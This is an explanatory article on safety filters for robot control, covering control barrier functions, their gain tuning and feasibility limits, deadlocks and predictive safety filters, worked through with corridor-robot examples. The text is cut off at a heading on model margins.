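# Control barrier functions and predictive safety filters for robots, and the limits of safety at the controller

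## What a safety filter does and what it must be told

A safety filter is a module in a robot's control software that sits between whatever proposes the robot's next command and the motors that carry it out. It passes a command if the robot will still be able to avoid every state its designer has declared unacceptable, such as a collision. Otherwise it changes or replaces the command. Researchers have run such filters on drones, four-legged robots, robot arms and small racing cars. Most of the literature concerns three families: control barrier functions, predictive safety filters and filters based on reachability analysis. Each can come with a mathematical guarantee that the robot stays safe, and each guarantee depends on information from outside the filter: a model of how the robot moves, an estimate of where it is, and a description of what counts as harm.

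### One command on its way to the motors

Suppose a wheeled robot is driving down a corridor towards a wall. Ten times a second, its nominal controller, the general name for whatever proposes commands, outputs a new acceleration. Without a filter, that acceleration goes straight to the motors. A filter takes the proposed acceleration and the robot's current position and speed, and sends the motors either the same acceleration or a different one. It treats all proposals the same way, whatever their source, and *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, counts hand-designed controllers, learned controllers and human operators among the possible sources.

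The main reason for keeping the filter separate is that it checks only the command a controller outputs, so it needs no insight into how the controller works. This helps when the controller is a large neural network, because a proof that the network never steers into a wall is hard to obtain and no longer holds after retraining. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, say that model-free reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error without a model of the robot, has no intrinsic guarantee. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, show that with a perfect filter, one that overrides only the commands that would make a failure unavoidable, the designer of the nominal controller can ignore safety and still reach the best task performance that safety permits. A learning algorithm could even try bad commands on the real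 machine without breaking it.

For most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute the perfect filter. Separating the nominal controller from the filter also has a drawback, because a controller that takes no account of the filter may trigger it repeatedly, making the motion jerky and slowing the task. Some researchers therefore give up part of the separation and train the nominal controller to account for the filter. In one such experiment described by Hsu and colleagues, adding the filter's own safety measure to the learning reward made the filter intervene less often.

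### State, model and command limits

The state, written x, is the set of quantities from which one can predict what happens next. For the robot in the corridor, these are its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards the wall. In a busier place, the state would also have to include the surroundings, such as the position and speed of a person walking nearby.

The command, written u, is here the acceleration. Motors and tyres limit it, say to between −1 and +1 metre per second squared. A dynamics model then gives the rate of change of the state, x′, for each state and command:

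x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

The term f(x) is the change that happens regardless of the command, and g(x) describes how the command affects the state. For the corridor robot, the model is d′ = −v and v′ = u. The distance shrinks at the current speed, and the command sets the acceleration. Many robots fit this form, in which the command enters only as a multiple of g(x), and this keeps the filter's calculation simple.

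The robot has no direct access to d and v. Its software computes a state estimate from the readings of wheel sensors and perhaps a laser rangefinder. Much of the theory omits this step. Wabersich and colleagues, for example, assume throughout their tutorial that the state can be measured continuously and directly.

### Why the safe set is smaller than it looks

The failure set contains the states that the designer has declared unacceptable. Here it is every state with d below zero, in which the robot would overlap the wall. Some states outside this set are also unsafe, because the robot can no longer stop in time. At full braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs v²/2 metres to stop, which is 0.125 metres from a speed of 0.5 metres per second and 1.125 metres from a speed of 1.5. A robot 1 metre from the wall and moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second still satisfies every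 limit on position, but even if it brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall one second later at 0.5 metres per second.

The safe set excludes such states. It contains only the states from which some allowed sequence of commands keeps the robot out of the failure set for ever. For a robot moving towards the wall, these are the states with d ≥ v²/2. The safe set also shrinks with speed in more complex systems. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the largest safe set of a model car on a small race track, with the same acceleration limit of 1 metre per second squared. As the car's speed rises, the safe region shrinks away from the edges of the track, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn away.

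Forward invariance makes it manageable to check that a robot will stay safe forever. A set is forward invariant if the controlled system never leaves it once inside. This depends on both the set and the controller. If the corridor robot starts with d ≥ v²/2 and brakes fully until it stops, the margin d − v²/2 stays constant during braking and the robot remains in the set. If it keeps driving instead, it leaves the set. A safety filter must make a safe set forward invariant whatever input the nominal controller proposes, and it can do this by preventing each individual exit.

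It is easy to find a safe set. For example, all the states in which the robot stands still away from the wall form one, but a filter built on it would never let the robot move. A filter's conservativeness is the extent to which it blocks or slows behaviour that would have been safe. This depends on more than how many safe states the filter rules out. Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulated races with each of several filters and counted the markers that the car passed in races without a collision. One learned filter wrongly classed safe states as unsafe at a rate of about 37%, but its car still passed 90 markers on average, against 80 with the exact largest safe set. They suggest that the learned filter was accurate in the states that matter for getting round the track, and that the car had little need to visit the safe states it ruled out.

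In 1942 Mitio Nagumo gave conditions under which the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set (translated by Menner and Lavretsky in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, 2024). Roughly, the motion must not point outwards anywhere on the boundary. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970, and researchers verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching arrived at it again in the 2000s. They used barrier certificates, which are functions of the state whose sign separates safe from unsafe states and whose change over time proves that no trajectory crosses from safe to unsafe. Control barrier functions extended the idea to systems in which a controller chooses the commands. The first version, from 2007, in effect required a command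 that keeps the function from decreasing at all, which is stricter than safety requires. The version now in use, from 2014, lets the function decrease inside the safe set, but the allowed rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary.

### Monitor, intervention and backup

Hsu and colleagues argue that all these filters, however different their mathematics, have the same three parts. A monitor tests the proposed command. An intervention rule determines what goes to the motors if the command fails the test. Both rely on the third part, a backup manoeuvre or control policy that can keep the robot safe without the nominal controller.

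In the corridor the backup is full braking, and the monitor checks whether the robot could still stop in time if it carried out the proposed command for one cycle and then braked. Suppose the robot is 1.3 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second, and the nominal controller keeps proposing zero acceleration. After one cycle of a tenth of a second, the robot would be 1.15 metres from the wall and need 1.125 metres to stop, so the command passes. In the next cycle the same command would leave only 1 metre, so the filter rejects it and brakes. The robot is then 1.005 metres from the wall, moving at 1.4 metres per second, and needs 0.98 metres to stop.

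Braking was still good enough in the second cycle because the first check had made sure of it. This is the whole mechanism of the guarantee, and it can be put in one line. Let b(x) be the backup's command in state x, and φ(x, u) the command that the filter sends on when the proposal is u. Let the monitor's value Δ(x, u) be zero or more only if x is not a failure and the backup can keep the robot safe from the state that u leads to. The filter must then satisfy

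if Δ(x, b(x)) ≥ 0, then Δ(x, φ(x, u)) ≥ 0 for every proposal u.

In words, whenever the backup would pass the test, the command the filter sends on must pass it too. If the backup passes in the robot's starting state, then by induction it passes in every later state. The filter might never carry out the full backup manoeuvre, but it must keep that option open. The definition of Δ guarantees only that a command that passes is safe. A command that fails may also be safe, and a weak backup makes such false alarms common.

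Intervention rules come in two main types. A switching filter leaves the nominal command alone until the last moment, then hands over to the backup. This rule interferes as rarely as possible but can make the robot jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set. An optimising filter finds the command closest to the nominal one that still passes the test, so it corrects the motion earlier and more gently. The three families differ mainly in how they represent the safe set. Reachability analysis computes the set in advance. A control barrier function describes it by the sign of a formula and limits how fast the formula's value may fall. A predictive filter represents it implicitly, by searching in each cycle for a plan that ends somewhere safe.

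### A guarantee with five premises

A safety guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures, much as developers of automated cars define the roads, weather and hours in which their system is meant to work. Hsu and colleagues say critics misread such guarantees as promises of absolute safety, which no machine can deliver. A safety filter's guarantee depends on five premises.

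1. The model is right within stated bounds. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the corridor robot needs 2.25 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, and a filter that calculates with 1.125 lets it drive past the last point at which it could have stopped. Designers can allow for such errors by adding a disturbance to the model and requiring safety for every disturbance up to a given size, or for all but a small probability. Wider bounds cover more surprises and leave a smaller safe set.

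2. The state estimate is right within stated bounds. If the rangefinder can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the filter has to use the shortest distance that fits the reading and brake 0.1 metres earlier. An error of 0.3 metres would defeat that precaution, and at 1.5 metres per second a reading that is 0.2 seconds old is already wrong by that much. Hsu and colleagues note that most methods take an accurate estimate for granted, and that modern applications put this assumption under growing strain.

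3. The failure set contains the harms that matter. The corridor robot's failure set lists the wall and nothing else, so the proof has no bearing on a cable across the floor. Wang and colleagues point out that in a changing environment nobody can specify the constraints completely beforehand, while most filters rely on calculations made before the robot goes to work.

4. An allowed safe command always exists, and the filter finds it in time. When no allowed command satisfies the filter's conditions, engineers speak of infeasibility. Braking always works for the corridor robot inside its safe set, but add a rule that it must keep ahead of a cart rolling behind it, and there will be moments when each rule can be met and both together cannot. In the simulated races of Wang and colleagues, two control barrier functions derived by hand kept the car free of collisions in only 68 and 86 of 100 runs,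 against 100 for the exact safe set. One of the two took account only of the track boundary. The other combined several conditions that were sound singly, with no assurance that they were sound together.

5. The backup is itself safe. Standing still in an empty corridor is harmless and the robot can keep it up indefinitely. A drone that cuts its motors falls. For predictive filters, Schoellig and colleagues state the requirement exactly: the backup plan must end in a set of states that some known controller can hold for good. A plan that ends anywhere else may only postpone the failure.

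Not all of these premises fail in a way that anyone can notice while the robot is running. Infeasibility is the easiest failure to notice, because the calculation returns no solution and the software can react. A wrong model may show up as a gap between the predicted and measured motion, if the measurements are sound. A hazard missing from the failure set has no effect on the filter's calculations, so the monitor passes the command and the robot carries it out.

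## A robot braking before a wall: control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) reduces the check on a command to one inequality. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or positive where the robot must stay and negative everywhere else. The inequality limits how fast h may fall.

The simplest example is a robot whose command is its velocity. Let p be its distance from a wall and u its velocity, negative when the robot moves towards the wall, so that p′ = u. The barrier function h = p may fall at a rate of at most γp, where γ is a constant that the designer picks. With γ = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 3 metres per second when it is 3 metres away, and at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. If the nominal controller keeps commanding full speed into the wall, the robot slows as it gets closer and never touches the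 wall.

### The inequality and its guarantee

For a robot with dynamics x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate of change of h has two parts. The part written L_f h(x) happens whatever the command, and the part L_g h(x)u depends on it. The function h is a CBF if, in every state of the region for which the designer claims safety, at least one allowed command satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a class-K function, meaning it is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0. Most designers use a straight line, α(h) = γh, as in the example above. On the edge of the set the right-hand side is zero, so the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition that h must not decrease there. Inside the set, α limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge. If noise or a modelling error puts the robot slightly outside, h is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so any command that satisfies the inequality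 makes h rise. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage because the filter then drives the robot back into the set.

Many commands may satisfy the inequality, and the filter looks for the one nearest to the nominal command u_nom:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the allowed commands u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

In any given state, L_f h, L_g h and α(h) are fixed numbers, so the constraint is linear in u. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and reliably. For the velocity-controlled robot, the filter needs no such software and sends on the larger of u_nom and −γp.

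By the theorem behind the method, the set is forward invariant if three conditions hold. First, h must be a CBF on a region that contains the whole set. Second, the gradient of h must not be zero anywhere on the edge of the set, since h′ would then be zero there for every command and the inequality would exclude none. Third, the command must satisfy the inequality everywhere and be a Lipschitz continuous function of the state, which means that the change in the command is at most proportional to the change in the state. This continuity ensures that the equation of motion has exactly one solution.

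The third hypothesis can fail in practice. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, point out that solving a quadratic program for the command at each instant does not guarantee Lipschitz continuity. In their example, a vehicle steers round a disc, and the steering it needs is a fraction whose denominator can come close to zero, so the steering can jump. To prevent such jumps, they pass the command through a smoothing system and add the corresponding constraints to the same program.

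Robot software also works in time steps, but the theorem is for continuous time. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a common discrete version, which requires h after each step to be at least 1 − γ times its value before the step.

### A robot with inertia

Most robots cannot choose their velocity at will. The corridor robot's command was its acceleration. With p for its distance from the wall, v negative during an approach and the command limited to between −u_max and u_max, its model is

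p′ = v, v′ = u.

Control engineers call this system a double integrator.

With h = p, the method now fails because h′ = v, which does not contain the command. At 3 metres from the wall, with γ = 1, the inequality holds only if the approach speed is at most 3 metres per second. At 2 metres per second every command satisfies it, so the filter has no effect, while at 4 metres per second no command does, so the filter has no solution.

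The command does appear in the second derivative of p, and the high-order CBF is a way to reach it. It turns the speed limit itself into a new barrier. Let

ψ₁ = v + α₁p,

which is non-negative as long as the robot keeps to the limit v ≥ −α₁p. Its derivative is u + α₁v, which the command does affect. Now apply the CBF inequality to ψ₁ with a second constant α₂:

u + α₁v ≥ −α₂(v + α₁p),

and rearrange:

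u ≥ −(α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂p.

The filter outputs the larger of the nominal acceleration and the right-hand side of the inequality. If some allowed acceleration always satisfies the inequality and the command is Lipschitz continuous, a robot that starts with p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −α₁p will satisfy both conditions forever.

The constants α₁ and α₂, usually called gains, determine when the filter intervenes. Suppose the robot is moving towards the wall at 3 metres per second and the nominal controller commands no braking. With both gains at 1 per second, the right-hand side becomes positive 6 metres from the wall and the filter starts to brake there. With both gains at 5, it starts at 1.2 metres. If the robot can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs only 0.9 metres to stop, so the low gains make it brake gently but long before it has to.

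### When the formula demands too much

Whether the motors can deliver what the formula demands is a separate question, and for the wall it has a short answer. Write s = −v for the approach speed. The braking that the filter demands is

(α₁ + α₂)s − α₁α₂p,

and this grows as p shrinks. The smallest p compatible with ψ₁ ≥ 0 at speed s is p = s/α₁. Put this in, and the terms with α₂ cancel:

(α₁ + α₂)s − α₂s = α₁s.

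So at approach speed s the formula can demand a braking of up to α₁s, whatever the value of α₂.

Suppose the robot can brake at up to u_max = 5 metres per second squared and approaches the wall at s = 3 metres per second. With α₁ = 1, the most braking the filter requires is 3 metres per second squared, 3 metres from the wall, and the motors can supply it. With α₁ = 5, the most it requires is 15 metres per second squared, 0.6 metres from the wall, which is three times what the motors can supply. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the robot hits the wall even under full braking because it needs 0.9 metres to stop.

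The true safe set explains the trouble. With a braking limit of u_max, the corridor robot's condition for stopping in time becomes

p ≥ v²/(2u_max) when v is negative.

In a plot of speed against distance, the edge of this set is a parabola, and the filter's limit, s = α₁p, is a straight line. The line lies inside the safe set at speeds below 2u_max/α₁, which is 2 metres per second for α₁ = 5. Above that speed the line lies outside the set, and the filter treats some states as safe even though the robot can't stop before the wall.

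The program already has no solution at half that speed. With α₁ = 5, a robot 0.3 metres from the wall and approaching at 1.5 metres per second is on the filter's line, and the formula requires braking at 7.5 metres per second squared. No allowed command brakes that hard, yet the robot could stop in 0.225 metres. Infeasibility therefore does not always mean a crash is certain, and software that responds to it with full braking would prevent one here.

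If the robot never exceeds a speed v_max, the gain is acceptable when α₁v_max ≤ u_max. The filter must then also enforce the speed limit, but at a single wall the two rules cannot conflict, because both only set a minimum for the acceleration. Without a speed limit, the braking that the filter may require is unbounded. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) considers the same wall with a command limit of 1 and notes that the only valid choice is then α₁ = 0. That filter never allows the robot to move towards the wall.

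Even a valid gain excludes some safe states. For speeds up to 3 metres per second, the largest valid α₁ is 5/3. With that gain, a robot approaching at 3 metres per second must be at least 1.8 metres from the wall to satisfy v ≥ −α₁p. A robot that starts 1 metre away at the same speed could stop with 10 centimetres to spare, but the guarantee does not cover it.

The braking demand α₁s is a worst case, and many runs never come near it. If a robot cruises at 3 metres per second with both gains at 5, the filter starts to slow it 1.2 metres from the wall. The demand peaks at about 5.5 metres per second squared, which is slightly too much for these motors but far less than the worst case of 15. For equal gains α and a steady approach, the peak is αs/e, where e ≈ 2.718, or a little over a third of the worst case.

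### Candidates, valid barriers and passively safe robots

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that robotics papers often skip the step worked through in the last few paragraphs. He calls a function a candidate CBF if it is non-negative only in states that satisfy the safety requirement at that moment. The distance to an obstacle qualifies and is easy to write down. A valid CBF must also leave at least one allowed command in every state of the set, under the real limits of the motors. The theorem applies only to valid CBFs. An author who invokes it for a candidate assumes that a safe command always exists and then concludes that the robot is safe, which Kim calls a tautology. His example is a double integrator at the wall, moving into it at the speed of light. If we assume that some safe controller exists, the theorem implies that it is safe.

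Kim also questions much of the experimental evidence. A system is passively safe if it stays in the set when the command is zero. The velocity-controlled robot is passively safe among fixed obstacles because it stands still at zero command. The same is true of a robot arm whose software sends joint velocities to a fast inner controller, at least if the model ignores that controller's errors. Kim describes a recurring pattern in which a paper proves its theorem for general dynamics, builds a barrier from the distance to obstacles and then tests it on a robot modelled in this way. The test succeeds, but it would have succeeded without the theorem, and it gives little reason to trust the filter on a machine with momentum.

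Zero velocity is a safe command only if the robot's command limits allow it and the surroundings do not move. If an obstacle moves, h changes even while the robot stands still, and safety then depends on how fast the obstacle can move compared with the robot. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025) gives an example of a robot that must always move forward, at a speed between 1 and 2. The original constraint function is a CBF for a velocity-controlled robot without command limits, but not for this robot.

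Kim tested the argument in simulation. Each trial put a disc-shaped robot with a radius of 0.25 metres in a 10-by-10-metre area with ten randomly placed round obstacles, each 0.4 metres in radius. He ran 100 trials per setting, with a time step of 0.01 seconds. He tested a naive constraint alongside the CBF. The naive constraint requires only that the robot's predicted position be free of collision one step ahead, or two steps ahead for the robot with inertia.

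The velocity-controlled robot and a three-jointed arm with velocity commands had no collisions in any setting, with either the CBF or the naive constraint. Once the robot had inertia and an acceleration limit of 5 metres per second squared, the naive constraint led to collisions in 87 to 93% of trials, depending on the speed limit. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 10 centimetres to stop but covers only 2 centimetres in two time steps, so the constraint takes effect too late.

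With high-order CBFs, the outcome depended on the tuning. Kim set the two gains equal and varied them along with the speed limit. With both gains at 1 or both at 2, no trial ended in a collision and the program always had a solution, whatever the speed limit. For higher gains, the table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision and, in brackets, the percentage in which the program became infeasible.

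| Both gains (per second) | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (0) | 31 (0) | 33 (4) | 32 (6) | 30 (5) |
| 4 | 17 (0) | 68 (1) | 68 (4) | 63 (5) | 60 (8) |
| 5 | 50 (1) | 80 (1) | 82 (2) | 77 (2) | 74 (7) |

The results agree with the wall example broadly but not in detail. Higher gains bring more collisions, and raising the speed from 1 to 2 metres per second brings many more at gains of 3 and above. But with gains of 2 and a speed of 5 metres per second, Kim recorded no collisions, although the worst-case demand at a wall is 10 metres per second squared, twice what the robot can deliver. A steady approach at that speed demands only about 3.7, which may partly explain the result. With gains of 4 and a speed of 1 metre per second, 17% of the trials ended in a collision, although the worst case at a wall is 4, which the robot can deliver. Unlike a robot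 facing a single wall, a robot among round obstacles in a plane passes them at an angle and may have more than one nearby, but the table does not show which difference mattered. It also does not show how many of the colliding robots had first passed through a state where the program was infeasible, although collisions far outnumber recorded infeasibility.

The low gains had no collisions, but Kim stresses that 100 trials without a collision do not show a tuning to be valid, although a collision does show it to be invalid under the tested conditions. For example, with a gain of 2, a robot heading for a straight wall 2.5 metres away at 5 metres per second meets both of the filter's starting conditions, but the filter then requires braking at 10 metres per second squared, which the motors cannot deliver.

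### Keeping the program feasible

Lower gains and a lower speed limit are the cheapest cure, and the robot pays for them by slowing down far from any danger. A better one for the wall is to put the braking distance into the barrier:

h = p − v²/(2u_max) when v is negative, and h = p otherwise.

For an approaching robot this gives h′ = v(1 − u/u_max). Full braking, u = u_max, makes h′ zero, so an allowed command satisfies the inequality at every speed and for every α. The set where h is non-negative is the true safe set, and the designer can raise the gain without requiring more braking than the motors can deliver.

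In the general method described by Ames and colleagues, the designer chooses an evading manoeuvre that respects the command limits, such as hard braking or a swerve, and defines h(x) as the smallest clearance the robot would have from then on if it began the manoeuvre in state x. Under mild conditions h is a valid CBF, and the manoeuvre's command always satisfies the inequality. For full braking before the wall, the smallest clearance is p − v²/(2u_max). *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) develops the same idea for more complicated robots, where h has no simple formula and the filter computes it by simulating the manoeuvre. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) presents a variant that starts from a barrier valid only without command limits and corrects it with a prediction based on a reference control law.

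The simulation has to compute the gradient of h as well as its value, and the computation grows with the number of state variables. To avoid this, So and colleagues train a neural network in advance to predict the worst future violation of the safety requirement under a given controller. They prove that the exact prediction is a CBF for any controller. A poor controller gives a small safe set, but one can add the resulting filter to it and train again on the filtered controller. On the double integrator, two such rounds produced a safe set that covered almost all of the true one. They applied the method to systems as large as a simulated F-16 jet with 16 state variables, and to two real quadcopters. The proof covers only the exact prediction, which the network approximates, so the guarantee still depends on someone checking the approximation.

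One can also compute a valid barrier numerically on a grid of states. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* reports that this took 1 minute and 24 seconds with 1,681 grid points for a velocity-controlled robot in the plane, and 2 hours and 50 minutes with 189,225 points for a planar robot with inertia, which has four state variables. According to So and colleagues, exact grid methods become impractical beyond about five state variables.

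Other remedies keep the barrier but loosen the inequality while the robot is running. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) studies filters in which the program chooses the permitted rate of decrease together with the command. Its example is a double integrator whose position x must stay between −1 and 1, so the filter must keep 1 − x² non-negative. This function peaks at x = 0, where acceleration does not affect its second derivative, −2v². At a speed of 1.5, that derivative is −4.5, and the standard high-order inequality holds only if α₁α₂ is at least 4.5. With lower gains, the command needed to satisfy the inequality grows without limit as the robot nears the midpoint. The program can therefore have no solution midway between the walls, even if the motors have no force limit.

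Letting the program briefly raise α₂ solves this, because ψ₁ is positive at the midpoint and a larger multiple of it makes the inequality easier to satisfy. Raising α₂ does not help where ψ₁ is zero, as it is for the robot 0.6 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second. No decay rate will stop that robot before the wall.

*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) collects further methods, including a generalisation of high-order CBFs that accounts for command limits from the start, and ways to adapt the gains during operation so that a barrier stays valid. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) combines the limits on states and commands in a single barrier. In a simulation with two obstacles, the robot's acceleration stayed within its limit. Even if a method works on one double integrator,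 engineers must still show that its optimisation program always has a solution for the next robot.

### Deadlock and other side effects

A filter with a valid barrier and a program that never fails can still stop the robot from doing its job. Suppose a velocity-controlled robot in the plane must reach the origin, and its nominal velocity at position (x, y) is (−x, −y), straight towards the goal. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0). If the robot approaches from the right along the x-axis, it meets the disc at (4, 0), where its nominal velocity points directly into the disc. The filter removes the inward component, which is the whole velocity, so the robot stops there permanently.

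A small push to the side ends this deadlock by letting the robot slide round the disc. The deadlock becomes stable if the nominal controller corrects sideways errors more strongly. With a nominal velocity of (−x, −5y), the pull back to the x-axis outweighs the tendency to slide away, so a robot that reaches the disc within about 41 degrees of (4, 0) slides to that point and stays there. Without the disc, the same controller would bring the robot to the goal from anywhere.

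Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, worked out where such deadlocks occur. They assume unlimited commands and a nominal controller that reaches its goal from every starting state when no filter interferes. The filter can then create new resting points only on the edge of the set. For a velocity-controlled robot and the ordinary squared distance, they are the points on the edge where

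nominal velocity = δ∇h, with δ negative,

in other words where the nominal motion runs at a right angle into the obstacle. Neither α nor the particular choice of h for the same set has any effect on where they are, so the designer cannot tune them away through the barrier.

If every deadlock around a single bounded obstacle in the plane is either stable or a saddle point, there is always one more saddle than there are stable points, so the total is odd. Almost any disturbance frees the robot from a saddle. The first controller above produces one saddle and no stable point, and the second produces two saddles with a stable point between them. Mestres and colleagues also found an obstacle shape for which every nominal controller that reaches the goal without the filter leaves at least one stable deadlock when the filter is added. In another of their examples, every point along a segment of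 the edge is a deadlock.

The robot can also keep moving without making progress. The same researchers constructed a three-dimensional case in which the filtered system circles forever on the surface of a ball. Some safe sets force the state to grow without limit under any controller. An artificial example for the robot with inertia is the rule v ≥ p − 1. Once the robot is more than 1 metre from the wall, it must move away faster and faster.

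Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, found a less artificial form of this runaway. They used the same braking formula, with gains of 2 and 3, on a system with a third state variable besides position and velocity. The nominal controller stabilised all three. With the filter in place, the position stayed non-negative, as the barrier required, but the third variable grew without bound. That variable tended to grow by itself, and controlling it required pushes in both directions, but the barrier allowed pushes in only one. In a second experiment, a cart balanced a pole, and the filter kept the pole within the required 60 degrees of upright, but the cart kept drifting along its track. In a later version, an additional torque between cart and pole, together with a stability condition in the same quadratic program, stopped the drift. For the unstable three-variable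 system with a single input, Choi and colleagues conclude that the designer must not use the CBF filter.

Steeper gains solve some of these problems. Mestres and colleagues prove that a linear α with a large enough slope keeps the robot's path bounded when the obstacle is bounded, and in the plane also prevents endless circling. In one cart experiment by Choi and colleagues, a controller designed to counter the drift failed with gains of 2 and succeeded with gains of 10. Both groups assume unlimited commands. On a real robot, a steep gain can make the program require more braking than the motors can give, so a designer who raises the gain to counter drift has to check again that the program is feasible.

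No setting of the gains removes the deadlock at the disc. The program optimizes only the current command and cannot compare a route to the left with one to the right, a limitation that Garg and colleagues call myopic. A planner can instead choose the route, testing each segment of a possible path against the CBF inequality before the robot sets off. Kim notes that if the barrier is conservative, the planner may find no route even though the robot would fit through the gap.

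## A miniature racing car: predictive safety filters

A control barrier function needs a formula for the set of safe states, which is hard to find for a machine with many state variables. A predictive safety filter avoids the need for this formula by searching, in every control cycle, for a plan that starts with the proposed command and ends in a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely. If it finds one, it sends the command to the motors.

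In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) designed their version for reinforcement learning, so that a learning algorithm could try out commands on a real machine. They adapted model predictive control, in which a controller plans some steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again from the new state. The filter plans only an escape, which the robot may never have to complete, whereas an ordinary predictive controller plans how to do the task.

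### The search for a plan

The filter works in time steps, so f(x, u) here stands for the state one step after the robot applies command u in state x. The designer chooses the horizon N, which is the number of steps in a plan. In each cycle the filter picks commands u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that

minimise ‖u₀ − u_nom‖

subject to these constraints:

- x₀ is the robot's current state, and x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) at every step;
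- every command u_i is within the command limits;
- every state x_i is outside the failure set;
- the last state, x_N, is in the terminal set.

The filter sends only u₀ to the motors. If some plan that meets all the constraints begins with u_nom, the minimum is zero and the filter sends u_nom unchanged. Otherwise it sends the command closest to u_nom that begins such a plan.

The terminal set extends the safety guarantee indefinitely beyond the end of a finite plan, because a known terminal controller can keep the robot safe from any state in the set. The simplest choice is a single state of rest, but Wabersich and colleagues point out that this can make the filter rather conservative. A designer can enlarge the set by using a controller that returns the robot to rest from any nearby state. For a machine that cannot rest, such as an aeroplane in flight, the terminal set can be a repeated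 path, such as a circle at constant height.

### Two more steps at full speed

The corridor robot from the earlier example is 1.5 metres from the wall, approaching at 3 metres per second, with a braking limit of 5 metres per second squared. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the terminal set is "standing still". The nominal controller's proposed input always keeps the speed constant. One step at full speed covers 0.3 metres. Full braking from that speed takes six steps and 0.9 metres.

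In the first cycle, one step at full speed followed by full braking would stop the robot 0.3 metres from the wall, so the filter passes the command. The next cycle starts 1.2 metres from the wall. The same plan would now stop the robot exactly at the wall, without overlap, so the filter passes the command again. In the third cycle the robot is 0.9 metres away, and another step at full speed would leave only 0.6 metres for braking, which is too little, so the filter rejects the command. Only immediate full braking still meets the constraints, so the filter sends that to the motors instead.

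Even with its largest valid gain, the linear barrier of the previous section would not have covered this starting position.

To certify one step at full speed, the filter needs a plan of at least seven steps, one at that speed and six of braking. With a horizon of five, the robot can lose at most 2.5 metres per second, so at 3 metres per second the problem has no solution, wherever the wall is. If the robot starts slower, the filter holds it to 2 metres per second even 100 metres from the wall, because after one step at constant speed only four remain for braking. In general, a horizon of N steps allows a steady speed of at most 0.5(N − 1) metres per second.

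A larger terminal set fixes this without longer plans. Suppose the set also contains the states in which the robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and has room to stop, with full braking as the terminal controller. A five-step plan is then enough, because after one step at full speed the robot needs only four more to slow from 3 metres per second to 1. If the terminal set were the entire true safe set, one step would be enough, but the designer would first have to compute that set, which the filter was meant to avoid.

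The set of states from which a plan exists is itself a safe set, although it is defined only implicitly. Wabersich and colleagues computed this set for a pendulum balanced upright, using horizons of 2, 5 and 20 steps. The set grew with the horizon and approached the largest safe set that the command limits permit.

### Why one plan leads to another

Suppose the filter has found a plan and the robot carries out its first command. If the model is right, the robot arrives in exactly the state the plan predicted. The remaining N − 1 commands are still within the limits and take the robot through safe states to the terminal set. There the terminal controller can supply one more command that keeps the robot in the set. Adding this command to the rest of the old plan gives a new plan of N steps.

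The filter can always fall back on this plan, though it will usually find one closer to the nominal controller's command. By induction, a robot that has a plan at the start has one in every later cycle, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility. In the corridor, the first plan was one step at full speed and six of braking. After the first step, the six braking steps remain, and adding "stay where you are" makes a new plan of seven steps.

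This proof needs a terminal set in which the robot can remain. The algorithm of 2018 asks for less. Its terminal controller must keep the robot within all limits for ever, but the robot may leave the terminal set while it does so. The extra command might then end outside the set, and a plan of full length might not exist. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle this case in three stages:

1. The filter looks for a plan of N steps. If it finds one, it sends the first command and notes the time.
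2. If it finds none, it looks for a shorter plan, with N reduced by the number of steps since the last full-length plan. The rest of that earlier plan always qualifies.
3. If the horizon has shrunk to zero, the robot is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

Suppose the horizon is seven steps and the filter last found a full-length plan at step 10. If later full-length searches fail, it would search for a six-step plan at step 11, a five-step plan at step 12 and so on, and hand over to the terminal controller at step 17. It tries for a full-length plan first in every cycle, so it can return to normal operation at any point. The shorter searches also look for the safe command nearest to the nominal one, so the robot follows the old plan exactly only when no other safe command is closer.

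### Margins for a model that is slightly wrong

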